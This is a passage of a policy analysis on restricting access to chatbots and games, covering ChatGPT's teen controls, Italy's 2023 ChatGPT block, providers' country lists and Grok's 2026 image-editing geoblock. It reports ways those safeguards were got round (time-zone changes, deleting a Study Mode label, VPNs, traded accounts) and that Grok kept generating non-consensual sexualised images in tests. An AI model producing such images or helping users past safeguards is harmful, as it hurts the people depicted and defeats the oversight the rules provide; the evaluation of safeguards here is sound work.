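A restriction can evidently stop much of an activity without reducing the harm that people blamed on it. The government wanted minors to benefit from playing less, but Wang found no measurable improvement in their study time, marks or health. Wang also examined scores in the city of Binzhou, where 19,203 final-year students were due to take a mock university entrance exam in January 2022. Those who had already turned 18 had been free to play for part of the term. Their extra freedom had no consistent effect on scores across the city, although scores fell slightly in academic high schools in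 areas where many people had internet access.

### How minors get round the Chinese limits

The most common workaround appears to be using a parent's account. In surveys of parents and students that Wang cites, about a third of minors had done this to get past the log-in restrictions. Some presumably did so without permission, but a parent who thinks the limits are too strict can log in for the child. An identity check works only if the account holder wants to keep others out, which also matters for identity checks on access to dangerous AI capabilities.

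Minors whose parents won't help them get around the limits could rent an adult's account from an online trader. Tencent took action against such traders in 2021, but a face check is probably a better defence, because the account's owner isn't there to pass it. Players can also use a VPN to reach foreign games that don't require a Chinese identity document. The limits apply only to online play, so minors can still play offline games.

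Most minors kept playing the same popular team games, according to Wang. This may explain why more of them borrowed accounts than switched to offline games. A teenager who wants to play Honor of Kings, one of China's most popular games, with friends can't replace it with a game that none of them play. Someone cheating in an exam needs only a correct answer, which any capable chatbot can supply. Switching to other products is therefore likely to be a smaller problem for game limits than for exam locks, and false identities a bigger one.

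### How quiet hours work in ChatGPT

In China the state decides when minors may play games, while each family decides whether and when to set quiet hours in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* presented quiet hours in September 2025 as one of several optional settings.

A parent and a teenager first link their accounts, with one sending an invitation and the other accepting it. The parent then sets a start and end time between which ChatGPT doesn't work on the teenager's account. Internet Matters, an online safety organisation, explains that the parent can also choose the days. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* notes that a parent can set only one window at a time, so a parent who wants to block both the night and the school day must also block the hours between them.

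Parents can also turn off individual functions, including voice conversations, image generation and the use of saved memories. By mid-2026 they also had switches for ChatGPT Work, which can run code and visit websites. One stops its code from connecting to online services, and another disables its built-in browser. These switches restrict capabilities, but parents can't schedule them. A parent can block all of ChatGPT at night or image generation all day, but can't block image generation only at night.

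Quiet hours cause very little overblocking, because a parent chooses them for one teenager. They are also easy to remove, because the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. OpenAI then notifies the parent, which may deter some teenagers, but ChatGPT is available again as soon as the accounts are unlinked.

### Early tests of the parental controls

The controls apply to an account, so the simplest way to avoid them is to use a different account or none. Consumer Reports found that a teenager could create a new account or use ChatGPT without logging in. Boyle, writing for the film review site Movieguide, also described new accounts as a way to avoid the controls, and reported that ChatGPT sometimes still generated images after a parent had switched that function off. OpenAI warned at launch that its guardrails were "not foolproof" and that people could deliberately bypass them.

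In *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*, Zhu tested the settings with a simulated teenager's account for the Family Online Safety Institute, an American non-profit. Zhu found problems including weak age checks and delays before restrictions took effect. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* points out that this evaluation, from November 2025, doesn't show how the current product performs. But OpenAI still warns on its help page that changed settings may not apply immediately and that existing conversations may continue under the old ones.

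### What changed in 2026

OpenAI has since tried to protect teenagers whose parents have not set anything up. In January 2026, it said it would estimate users' ages from signals such as what they discuss and when they are active. Adults mistaken for minors can prove their age through an outside identity service. In July, OpenAI let parents have new conversations start by default in Study Mode, which gives hints and questions instead of finished answers.

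OpenAI published *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* on 18 August 2026. The company now puts users in a teenage version of ChatGPT if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reports that teenagers can now set quiet hours for themselves. They or their parents can also set Study Hours, a daily period when Study Mode comes on automatically. ChatGPT is meant to suggest a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours.

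The most thorough test of these features is *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families. Its testers used more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them after the launch. Quiet hours closed the app as promised, and the only way the testers found to open a chat on the restricted account during those hours was to change the device's time zone.

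OpenAI evidently takes the family's time zone from the teenager's device. It could close the gap by using the time zone of the parent's device, or by asking the parent to approve any change. The first solution would sometimes block the wrong hours when parent and child were in different time zones, but that seems a minor drawback.

Study Hours were much weaker. ChatGPT applied them by adding the label "@study" to the start of each message, and a teenager could delete the label before sending. After testers deleted it once in a chat, ChatGPT behaved as usual and completed every assignment they gave it. Common Sense Media calls the feature "a default, not a lock". Even with Study Mode on, a menu often included an option to show the answer.

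The break reminders also missed long periods of use. The testers saw only two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a chat of more than 150 messages. None appeared in three-hour sessions in which they sent close to 400 prompts across several chats. ChatGPT was apparently measuring the length of each chat rather than a teenager's total time in the app, so starting a new chat reset the count.

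Age estimation failed on every account tested, although there were only a few. Testers registered several users as 19-year-olds and wrote as young teenagers for seven days, sending about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as locker combinations and middle-school homework. Some said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but no account moved to the teenage version. The system may need more than a week of evidence, or it may give a lot of weight to the registered age. In either case, a teenager who opens a second account as an adult can probably use it during quiet hours for many nights.

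A teenager can also open another company's chatbot. In a 2026 survey by Common Sense Media's research institute, 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used an AI chatbot, and 40% of the whole age group mentioned ChatGPT. Even if every parent turned on quiet hours, they would therefore cover at most about 60% of young chatbot users. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many parents have turned them on.

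## Blocking a chatbot by country: Italy in 2023 and the providers' country lists

A chatbot provider can guess a user's country more easily than a user's age, because every connection carries an IP address. OpenAI has never opened ChatGPT to some countries, including China and Russia. For four weeks in 2023 it also closed the service in Italy, where many people were already using it. Neighbouring countries kept their access, so economists could look for the effects of the closure by comparing Italy with them.

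### How ChatGPT left Italy and came back

On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT had a data breach. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order temporarily banning OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Rome court that later heard the dispute recounts these events in its judgment (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

The order was addressed to OpenAI, not to Italy's network operators. A chatbot cannot answer a message without processing it, so OpenAI itself blocked users in Italy, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023). The Italian block depended on one company's judgement of who was in Italy, whereas in Kenya each network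 operator carried out the Telegram block in its own way.

On 3 April, OpenAI offered to meet the regulator, and they spoke by video two days later. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) ("Order of 11 April 2023") then set nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April to get the ban suspended. It had to explain how it used personal data to train its models, let people object to that use, and let them have false statements about themselves corrected or deleted. It also had to ask everyone connecting from Italy for their age and turn away anyone who said they were under 18.

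The other two conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had to propose a proper age verification system by 31 May and start introducing it by 30 September. It also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April. *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands* (Chan, 2023) reports that OpenAI gave the new objection form to users throughout the European Union, so the Italian order changed the service in other countries too. The age check was weak. Screenshots showed a button that asked users to confirm their age, which a 12-year-old could also press.

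The Garante used the block to make OpenAI change its practices, so it didn't matter much if some Italians got around it. The prospect of similar orders across the EU probably put much more pressure on OpenAI than lost Italian sales did. OpenAI later told SecurityWeek that a €15 million fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, which implies revenue of a little over €750,000. In January 2025 the Garante announced a block on another chatbot, China's DeepSeek.

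### The effect on Italian programmers

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, looked for the block's effect on programmers using GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. Their main measure was whether a user published a release (a version of a program that others can install) on a given day. They took the change in Italy between 27–28 March and 3–4 April and subtracted the change in the other two countries over the same days.

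In the first two working days after the ban, the chance that a user who listed an employer or other organisation would publish a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, about half the usual rate of 2.4%. There was no significant difference over the next three working days. Users who listed no organisation showed no significant fall, and broader measures, such as a user's total number of actions on the site, did not clearly change.

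The 50% figure is based on very few releases. About 960 of the Italian users listed an organisation, so a fall of 1.2 points over two days is about 23 missing releases. The study's margin of error includes any fall from about 9% to 91%. A true fall of 50% would also be surprising when ChatGPT was only four months old. Even if everyone who lost access had stopped publishing, releases could have halved only if those people normally produced half of them.

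The researchers replaced this paper a year later with one that reached a different conclusion. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used data on more than 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison group, and covered four working days before and after the ban. It also replaced releases with broader measures of programmers' output.

Overall, the ban had no significant effect on the amount or quality of Italian users' output, although they closed fewer issues (reported bugs and other open tasks). Less experienced users (those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later) became more productive. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing beginners down, or that the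 chatbot had distracted them.

The second version is more reliable because it has a larger sample and broader measures. The researchers also repeated the analysis for the week before Easter 2022 to check whether the holiday could explain the results, and found no similar pattern. But the gain for beginners is still uncertain. The evidence for the rise in output is fairly weak, and dividing users into groups and testing many outcomes makes a chance result more likely. Some findings, including the improvement in quality, remained statistically significant after a correction for this.

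*Beyond Code* (2025) studied the same ban and found that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately afterwards. That average includes all developers, even those who never used ChatGPT and those who kept using it through a VPN. If a third of developers had been using it and half of those got round the block, only a sixth would have lost access, and their productivity would have had to fall by about 52% to produce that average. Either far more developers depended on ChatGPT than this example assumes, or the estimate is too high.

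The three results can't all describe the same thing, and they leave it unclear whether the ban's overall effect was positive or negative. One reason the effect is hard to find may be that users switched to other tools. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, stayed available in Italy throughout the ban.

### VPN searches and Tor

Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs that people were getting round the block. Some data on VPN demand are available for Italy, unlike for the exam blocks. On 3 April, the first working day after the ban, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than the researchers' model predicted for Italy without a ban. Google's scale sets the busiest day at 100, so the points aren't percentages of all searches. The increase faded over the next three days and averaged about 21 points over the week.

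Someone who has installed a VPN has no reason to search for one again, so a fall in searches doesn't mean that people had given up. *Beyond Code* found that searches stayed higher during the ban and returned to their earlier level once ChatGPT came back. Neither study measured how many people used a VPN, or how many of them used it to reach ChatGPT.

The researchers also had figures for Tor, a network that hides a user's location by passing traffic through several volunteers' computers. The number of Italians connecting to Tor directly hardly changed, but the number using bridges, which are unlisted entry points, rose by about 9.4% over the working week.

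Kreitmeir and Raschky interpret the rise in bridge users as people trying to get around ChatGPT's block, but that explanation doesn't fit how bridges work. A bridge hides the use of Tor from the user's own internet company but changes nothing for the website being visited, which is where OpenAI had put its block. The rise may therefore have had another cause, or the users may have misunderstood what a bridge does.

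Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks. The block was therefore probably more effective against employees who followed these rules than against people using a laptop at home.

### ChatGPT in countries where OpenAI doesn't offer it

Italy's block was too short to show whether a country restriction can keep people away from a chatbot for long, so China is a better test. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT there, and the Chinese government has told the country's technology companies not to provide it. In ChatGPT's first months, anyone opening an account needed an IP address and a phone number from a permitted country.

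*Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) measured how often scientists in such countries used ChatGPT anyway. The study examined abstracts of preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal has reviewed them. The preprints came from two collections, one in biology and medicine and the other mainly in computing, mathematics and physics.

To detect ChatGPT's help, they had it polish thousands of abstracts written before it existed, then trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate", and underused others. The classifier combined four standard methods and flagged an abstract if their average probability was above 50%. It outperformed two commercial detectors on abstracts not used in its training and on 70 published papers whose authors had declared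 using AI.

In the first two months after ChatGPT's release, the share of abstracts the classifier flagged did not differ significantly between countries with and without legal access. By August 2023, it flagged about 22.3% of abstracts from China and 11.1% of those from countries with legal access. Over the whole period to March 2024, after adjusting for subject and month, use was higher in countries without legal access, by 7.9 percentage points in biology and medicine and 2.2 points in the other collection.

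Several things could bias these figures:

- **False alarms.** The classifier flagged 2% to 4.5% of abstracts written before ChatGPT existed. The rates for restricted countries were about the same as elsewhere in biology and medicine, and lower in the other collection, so false alarms don't explain the gap.
- **Other chatbots.** Some of the flagged text may have come from a different model. But Baidu's Ernie Bot, the first major legal alternative in China, opened to the general public only on 31 August 2023, after the gap had appeared.
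- **Different uses.** The method detects only help with writing. Scientists who write English as a second language have more reason to get an abstract polished. Their colleagues in English-speaking countries may use ChatGPT to write code or summarise papers, which leaves no trace in an abstract.
- **Unrepresentative instructions.** The researchers chose the requests with which ChatGPT polished the training examples. If scientists in some countries typically word their requests differently, the classifier may be better at detecting their use.
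- **Help from abroad.** The study counts a paper as lacking access if none of its authors was in a permitted country. One of them may still have used ChatGPT on a trip, or paid a foreign editing company that used it.

The hardest thing to estimate is how much ChatGPT would have been used without the restrictions. If 30% of Chinese abstracts would have involved ChatGPT, the restrictions prevented about a quarter of that use (1 − 22.3/30 ≈ 0.26). Bao and colleagues tried to address this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, since demand for help with English should be similar there. Use was still 2.2 percentage points higher where ChatGPT was unavailable. But more than 80% of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, so the comparison is largely between China and a few of its neighbours, which may differ in other ways.

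The paper's conclusion that the restrictions proved ineffective is therefore a little too strong. The restrictions clearly failed to keep ChatGPT away from a large minority of Chinese scientists, but they may have deterred others. Scientists are also hard to restrict because they are skilled with computers, are under pressure to publish in English, and work in teams, where one person with access can polish everybody's papers.

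They apparently went to this trouble for a modest benefit. In biology and medicine, preprints that showed signs of ChatGPT use ranked about two percentiles higher in views and downloads than the same senior author's other work, but had no clear advantage in citations or in the journals that accepted them.

### How a provider judges where a user is

Providers can combine several clues to a user's location. Each clue indicates something slightly different from the user's physical location, so each fails in a different way.

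| Signal | What it shows | Whom it may wrongly admit | Whom it may wrongly refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | Where the connection appears to come from | People whose traffic passes through a permitted country | People whose employer routes traffic abroad, or whose address the database has misplaced |
| Phone number | Which country issued the number | People who have a foreign number | Recent immigrants who still use their old number |
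| Payment card | Where the bank or billing address is | People with a foreign bank account | Foreign students and workers with a card from home |
| Device location | Where the phone or laptop reports itself to be | People whose device reports a false position | People who refuse to share their location |
| Account history | Where someone opened and used the account | People who have since moved, or taken over another person's account | Travellers and people who have just returned |
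| Company ownership | Who controls the customer | Companies with a hidden owner | Staff with no connection to the owner's government |

IP addresses are the easiest signal to use, and the location databases that Nabi and colleagues tested rarely put an ordinary connection in the wrong country. Most such mistakes would be harmless to a chatbot's users, because the database would confuse one permitted country with another. But if 100 million people in permitted countries use a service in a day, and the database places one in 1,000 of them in a forbidden country, the provider wrongly refuses 100,000 people.

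Both OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, check more than the IP address. According to Anthropic's late-2025 help page *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*, users had to be physically in a supported location and have a phone number from one. Someone who had just moved from China to France and kept a Chinese number would meet the first condition but not the second. Anthropic also told customers in 2025 to make sure that their billing address matched their card's country of origin. A mismatch can indicate a false address, or that the customer lives abroad and uses a card from home.

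OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, a help page updated in late 2026, warns that the company blocks people who pay with a method from an unsupported country, and that customers may have trouble logging in while travelling in one. It advises customers who still see the unsupported-country error after returning home to clear the browser's stored data or try another browser. The browser has evidently kept data from the trip that makes the service treat the user as still abroad.

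Device location is more precise than an IP address, because a phone can use satellites and nearby Wi-Fi networks to find its position to within metres. But a chatbot normally needs the user's permission to read the device's location, and it has to rely on what the device reports, just as ChatGPT's quiet hours rely on the time zone the device reports.

Checking several signals makes a restriction harder to get past but also blocks more legitimate users. Suppose a provider uses three independent checks, each of which stops 60% of people in forbidden countries and wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate users. If users have to pass all three, 6.4% of people in forbidden countries get in (0.4³), and the provider wrongly refuses about 3% of legitimate users.

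Real signals are not independent. Someone who buys a ready-made account may get a permitted phone number, payment method and history together, so checking all three may be little better than checking one. Bao and colleagues note that a trade in accounts and intermediary services emerged quickly after ChatGPT's launch. They consider this trade the likely reason the country restrictions failed, although they had no direct measurements of it.

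A provider can use the same signals to restrict one function instead of the whole service, as xAI did in 2026 with image editing in its chatbot Grok. The same errors occur, but a user who is wrongly refused loses only that function.

### The country lists

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries it serves and treats every other place as closed. It says on the list for its developer interface that it has no separate list of unsupported countries. This approach is cautious because a territory nobody has thought about stays closed until someone adds it. The list therefore has to cover even very small places. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* has a separate entry for the Åland Islands, a self-governing part of Finland with its own country code. A list that named only Finland might shut them out by mistake.

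OpenAI may block or suspend an account for using its services in an unsupported country or for offering access there, even if the account holder is somewhere else. In July 2024, according to Bao and colleagues, the company took further action against users in unsupported territories after it kept detecting traffic from China on its developer interface.

Closing a reseller's accounts works only if the provider finds them quickly. Suppose a reseller shares each account among 20 customers and pays $20 to replace one that the provider closes. If the provider finds 10% of the accounts each week, replacements cost an average of $2 per account per week, or 10 cents per customer. If it finds half of them each week, the cost rises to only 50 cents per customer. Customers who want access badly enough would hardly notice either amount, although they might tire of losing their saved conversations.

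### Anthropic's ownership rule

Companies can also gain access through a foreign subsidiary. Anthropic's country rules already excluded China, Russia, North Korea and Iran in September 2025, RTÉ reports. But Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) disclosed that companies from restricted regions were still using its services, for example through subsidiaries in other countries. The announcement gives no figures for how many companies did this or how much they used Claude.

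Anthropic responded by banning organisations controlled by companies in unsupported regions, wherever the organisations operate. The ban includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by such companies. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

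This restriction depends on ownership as well as place. An engineer in Singapore may lose access because of who owns the employer, while someone who works for a different company in the same shared office keeps it. Anthropic argues that Chinese law can force companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that these companies could use Claude's answers to train competing models. Neither reason depends much on where the engineer works.

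Indirect ownership can be hard to calculate. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Ireland. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company 36% of the Irish firm, which is below the limit. But the Chinese company controls the holding company, which controls the Irish firm. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how to count such a chain, though the broader ban on control from an unsupported region would probably cover it.

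The provider also can't tell from a chatbot request who owns the customer. It has to check company registers or ask the customer, and either source can be out of date. Those checks may be reasonable for a large business contract but are hard to justify for millions of small accounts. The rule is therefore likely to affect well-known companies most, because they have lawyers who will read it and more to lose if Anthropic finds a violation.

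Governments can also change the rules suddenly. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two models after a US export control directive, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm advised companies to check whether their internal tools, sales platforms or other software used either model, because employees might rely on one without knowing it. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

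### Where the user sits and where the computing is done

Software that calls a model in the background also makes it harder to tell where the user is. Suppose a nurse in Kenya uses a medical app whose servers are in Germany, and the app sends the nurse's question to a model in the United States. The model's provider sees a request from Germany. It can apply its country rules to the nurse only if the app passes on the nurse's location or enforces the rules itself.

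Where the model runs is a separate matter. Anthropic's *Where are your servers located?* explains that, by default, the company may send business customers' requests to servers in selected countries in the United States, Europe, Asia and Australia. Some customers can choose the region instead, which they may want to do if privacy laws or contracts limit where their data can go.

Choosing a region for processing doesn't change who may use the model. A company that keeps its data in Europe can still have employees in Brazil who use the model, and a person in an unsupported country remains ineligible even if the computing happens in the United States. A government that wants to keep a capability from people in a particular country needs rules about users, because rules about servers protect data or determine which country's police and courts can most easily reach it.

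Where the company was established also mattered in the Italian case. European privacy law protected people in Italy even though OpenAI was an American company with no office in the EU when it launched ChatGPT. Any national regulator could act for people in its own country. Once a company has a main office in the EU, however, the regulator in that country takes the lead on cross-border cases.

OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and the Irish regulator recognised it as the company's EU base on 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened proceedings against OpenAI that January, and in November it imposed the €15 million fine. Among other things, it accused the company of training its models without a proper legal basis, failing to check users' ages, and not running the information campaign it had ordered in 2023.

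The Garante argued that it could still decide the case because the violations were complete before February 2024. OpenAI replied that the case should have moved to Ireland because the Garante had not made a final decision when the Irish office gained its new status. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma agreed with OpenAI and annulled the fine. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Garante had already removed its decision from its website.

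The court based its judgment on which regulator could punish OpenAI, so the judgment doesn't show that the 2023 block was unlawful or that the Garante's complaints were wrong. A block like Italy's, which lasted four weeks, is still possible because EU privacy law lets a national regulator take urgent measures in its own territory for up to three months, even when another country's regulator has the lead.

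## Grok's image editing, restricted by country in 2026

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, available on his social network X, on its own website and in its own app. In January 2026, X announced that it would stop Grok from generating pictures of real people in revealing clothing in countries where such pictures are illegal. The rest of the chatbot would keep working. OpenAI's country rules depend only on where a user is. Enforcing X's rule also requires recognising forbidden pictures, so it combines a place restriction with a context restriction.

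### How the restriction came about

xAI introduced an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content in the summer of 2025, according to Desmarais (2026). In late December, X users began asking Grok's account to alter photos of real women and children, for example by undressing them or putting them in bikinis, and the account posted the results in public. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reports more than 4.4 million images in nine days. By the newspaper's conservative estimate, at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

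AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined more than 20,000 of Grok's images and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. About 2% of the images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but that figure is rough because the ages were estimated using Google's Gemini model.

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported on 3 January that a post from Grok's account had acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes. The first limit came six days later, when Grok began telling X users that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. The separate Grok app still generated images for free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On X, the limit blocked free users only when they made requests in public replies.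 They could still edit images on the desktop site or by pressing and holding a picture in the X app, according to TechSpot. A spokesperson for the British prime minister complained that X had simply turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service", Fortune (2026) reports.

On 14 January X announced stricter rules:

- **Editing.** Grok's account would no longer alter photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This applied to all users, including subscribers, in every country.
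- **Generating.** X would "geoblock" new images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing where they are illegal. The statement, quoted by DW, applies this to the Grok account and to "Grok in X", and doesn't mention the separate website or app.
- **Paying.** Only subscribers would be able to create or edit images with Grok on X at all, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Only the second rule depends on the country. X did not list the countries where that rule applies, but TechSpot names the United Kingdom as one.

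To apply a rule only "where it's illegal", the company must track many countries' laws and when they change. According to Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, sharing an intimate image of someone without consent was already an offence in Britain in January, but creating one became an offence only on 6 February. The company must also decide whether a picture of someone in a bikini counts as intimate under each country's law.

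The rule depends on the location of the user, who may be far from the person in the picture. Someone in a country without such a law could generate an image of a British woman and post it where her colleagues would see it. This is less of a problem for an exam lock, because a candidate has to receive the answer in the exam room.

### What testers found afterwards

On the day of the announcement, Musk invited X users to try to break Grok's image moderation. The Washington Times tried the edit button on X the next day. WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* describes tests by its own reporters and by AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit. Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain ran the largest test, and The Independent published their results.

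| Tester | Date in 2026 | Country | Route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Times | 15 January | – | Edit button on X | Free users could still change images |
| WIRED | January | UK and US | Grok website, free accounts | Grok removed clothing from both photos of men |
| WIRED | January | UK | Grok app | The app asked for a year of birth |
| AI Forensics | January | – | Grok website | Grok put a person in a bikini and produced nudity that it would not produce on X |
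| Reuters | 14–16 January | UK and US | Grok | 45 of 55 requests produced sexualised images (82%) |
| Reuters | 27–28 January | UK and US | Grok | 29 of 43 requests produced sexualised images (67%) |

Only the Reuters test is large enough to give a meaningful rate. The reporters, six men and three women, submitted fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked Grok to show them in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. In the first round, 45 requests succeeded. In 31 of these, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that the image would be used to degrade the person.

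The catch rate was therefore about 18% in the first round and 33% in the second. The improvement could be due to chance, since a gap that wide would appear about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that X and xAI did not answer questions about what they changed between rounds.

These rates combine American and British requests, so they can't show whether the country rule made Grok refuse more often in Britain. The first round also began on the day of the announcement, so some requests may have come before the new rules took effect. X had promised to block revealing clothing, but the reporters asked for poses, so some of the images may not have broken any announced rule. They were still sexualised images of people who, Grok had been told, had not agreed to them.

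WIRED's test used only two photos, but it bears more directly on the country rule. Grok's website removed clothing from photos both for a user in the United States and for a user in Britain, where the geoblock applied. This may not have broken X's promise, which covered only Grok on X.

Desmarais reports that a think tank examined user-generated Grok content in mid-January and found that an overwhelming majority of it showed nudity or sexual activity. This shows what people were using the tool for, but not how often it refused requests. The total would also include adult images of imaginary people, which X had not promised to block.

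Months later, WIRED found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Some may predate the restrictions, which would mean xAI had failed to remove old images rather than to block new ones. But guides to bypassing the restrictions were also circulating openly.

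### Why every route needs the same rule

If Grok refuses a request in a public reply on X, the user can press the edit button or open Grok's website a few seconds later, without a VPN, another company's product or any technical skill. People are therefore likely to switch between routes to the same model more often than they switch between companies.

The formula for misuse prevented shows how much this matters, if each route counts as a separate service. Suppose that 60% of would-be misusers first try a public reply, that a rule there stops 90% of them, and that 80% of those it stops succeed through another route. The rule then prevents only about 11% of the misuse:

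**0.6 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) ≈ 0.11**

If the same rule covers every route, coverage rises to 1 and the people it stops have to find another company's tool. If half of them do, the rule prevents 45%:

**1 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45**

These numbers are invented, but they show why extending a fairly good filter to every route can achieve more than perfecting it on one.

Restricting only the public replies still had some value. In late December, Grok's own account posted each image, often where everyone following the conversation could see it. To share an image made on the website, a user has to download it and post it from a personal account, which takes more effort and leaves a clearer record of who shared it.

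Keeping several routes consistent also takes staff. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites reports that, according to internal documents, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year.

### Countries that blocked Grok altogether

Malaysia and Indonesia were the first countries to block Grok, according to *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026). The Philippines also blocked it. A network operator can make Grok's website and app unreachable, but it can't block Grok's replies on X without blocking X itself. So unless a country blocks all of X, its block works best on the website and app, which X's own announcement left out.

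The Philippines and Malaysia lifted their blocks after X announced its new rules, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. If those rules were all they obtained, they settled for less than Italy did with ChatGPT in 2023. The Italian regulator set nine conditions with deadlines and could check most of them by opening the website. X's promise was harder to check because it depended on how often a filter worked and on an unpublished list of countries. Two weeks after the announcement, Reuters' reporters still got sexualised images from two-thirds of their requests.

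A government that has blocked Grok could make its own tests a condition of lifting the block. It could send a fixed set of requests through every route to Grok from a local connection, restore access once Grok refused nearly all of them, and repeat the test each month. Ofcom did something similar as part of an investigation. In February and March, its researchers studied X and Grok on X using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to its *Transparency notice*.

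### What regulators and courts had done by late 2026

Ofcom opened its investigation into X on 12 January. Britain's Online Safety Act covers search services, pornography and services where users share content with one another. Ofcom could therefore investigate illegal images on X, but it said on 3 February that it could not investigate the creation of such images in the standalone Grok service. The British data protection regulator opened a separate investigation into both X and xAI the same day.

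By October, Ofcom had made no finding on the Grok images. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, narrows the case to illegal content. Ofcom had also discovered that accounts without an age check could, in certain circumstances, open age-gated pornography on X. X fixed the flaw immediately. It was not directly related to the Grok reports, but it also involved a rule that X had applied in some places and not in others. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

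The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January and had not reached a decision by early December. Vergnolle points out that X filed three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act without mentioning Grok, and rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed all three Grok variants, because each is either part of X or a related system. If the Commission agrees, a platform will no longer be able to leave a variant out of its risk assessment by calling it a separate product.

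The EU fined X €120 million in late 2025, before the scandal, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). A new EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect around the start of December 2026. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in a document for its stock market listing, according to Clubic.

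xAI, now called SpaceXSI, gave its fullest public reply in a lawsuit brought by Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, over sexualised images that users had made of her with Grok. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) summarises the defence, which the company filed in October. The company said it had removed images that broke its terms. It argued that the remaining images did not breach Asato's privacy because sensible viewers would recognise them as AI-generated and implausible. It also argued that it had not determined what users wrote in their prompts.

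Asato wants the court to order permanent technical measures that prevent Grok from making manipulated images of her. Such an order would protect her from users in any country, which a country rule can't do. But to obey it, the company would have to recognise Asato's face in uploaded photos, or stop Grok from editing photos of real people at all.

### Where a country rule can sit

When a user types an image request into X's website or app, it goes to the company's servers. A language model may interpret or rewrite the request before an image generator, Aurora in Grok's case, makes the picture. In its announcement, X mentioned only "technological measures", so it is unclear at which of these steps it applied its rule.

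The simplest place to apply a country restriction is the app's own code, which can hide the edit button from users in certain countries. But each app and website needs its own version of the rule, and developers can easily forget one. The paid-only limit of 9 January had this kind of gap, since it applied to public replies but not to the edit button.

A check on the company's servers, just before the image generator runs, can cover every request, whichever app it came from. It can look up the user's country from the IP address and account. The company then has to update its list of countries in only one place.

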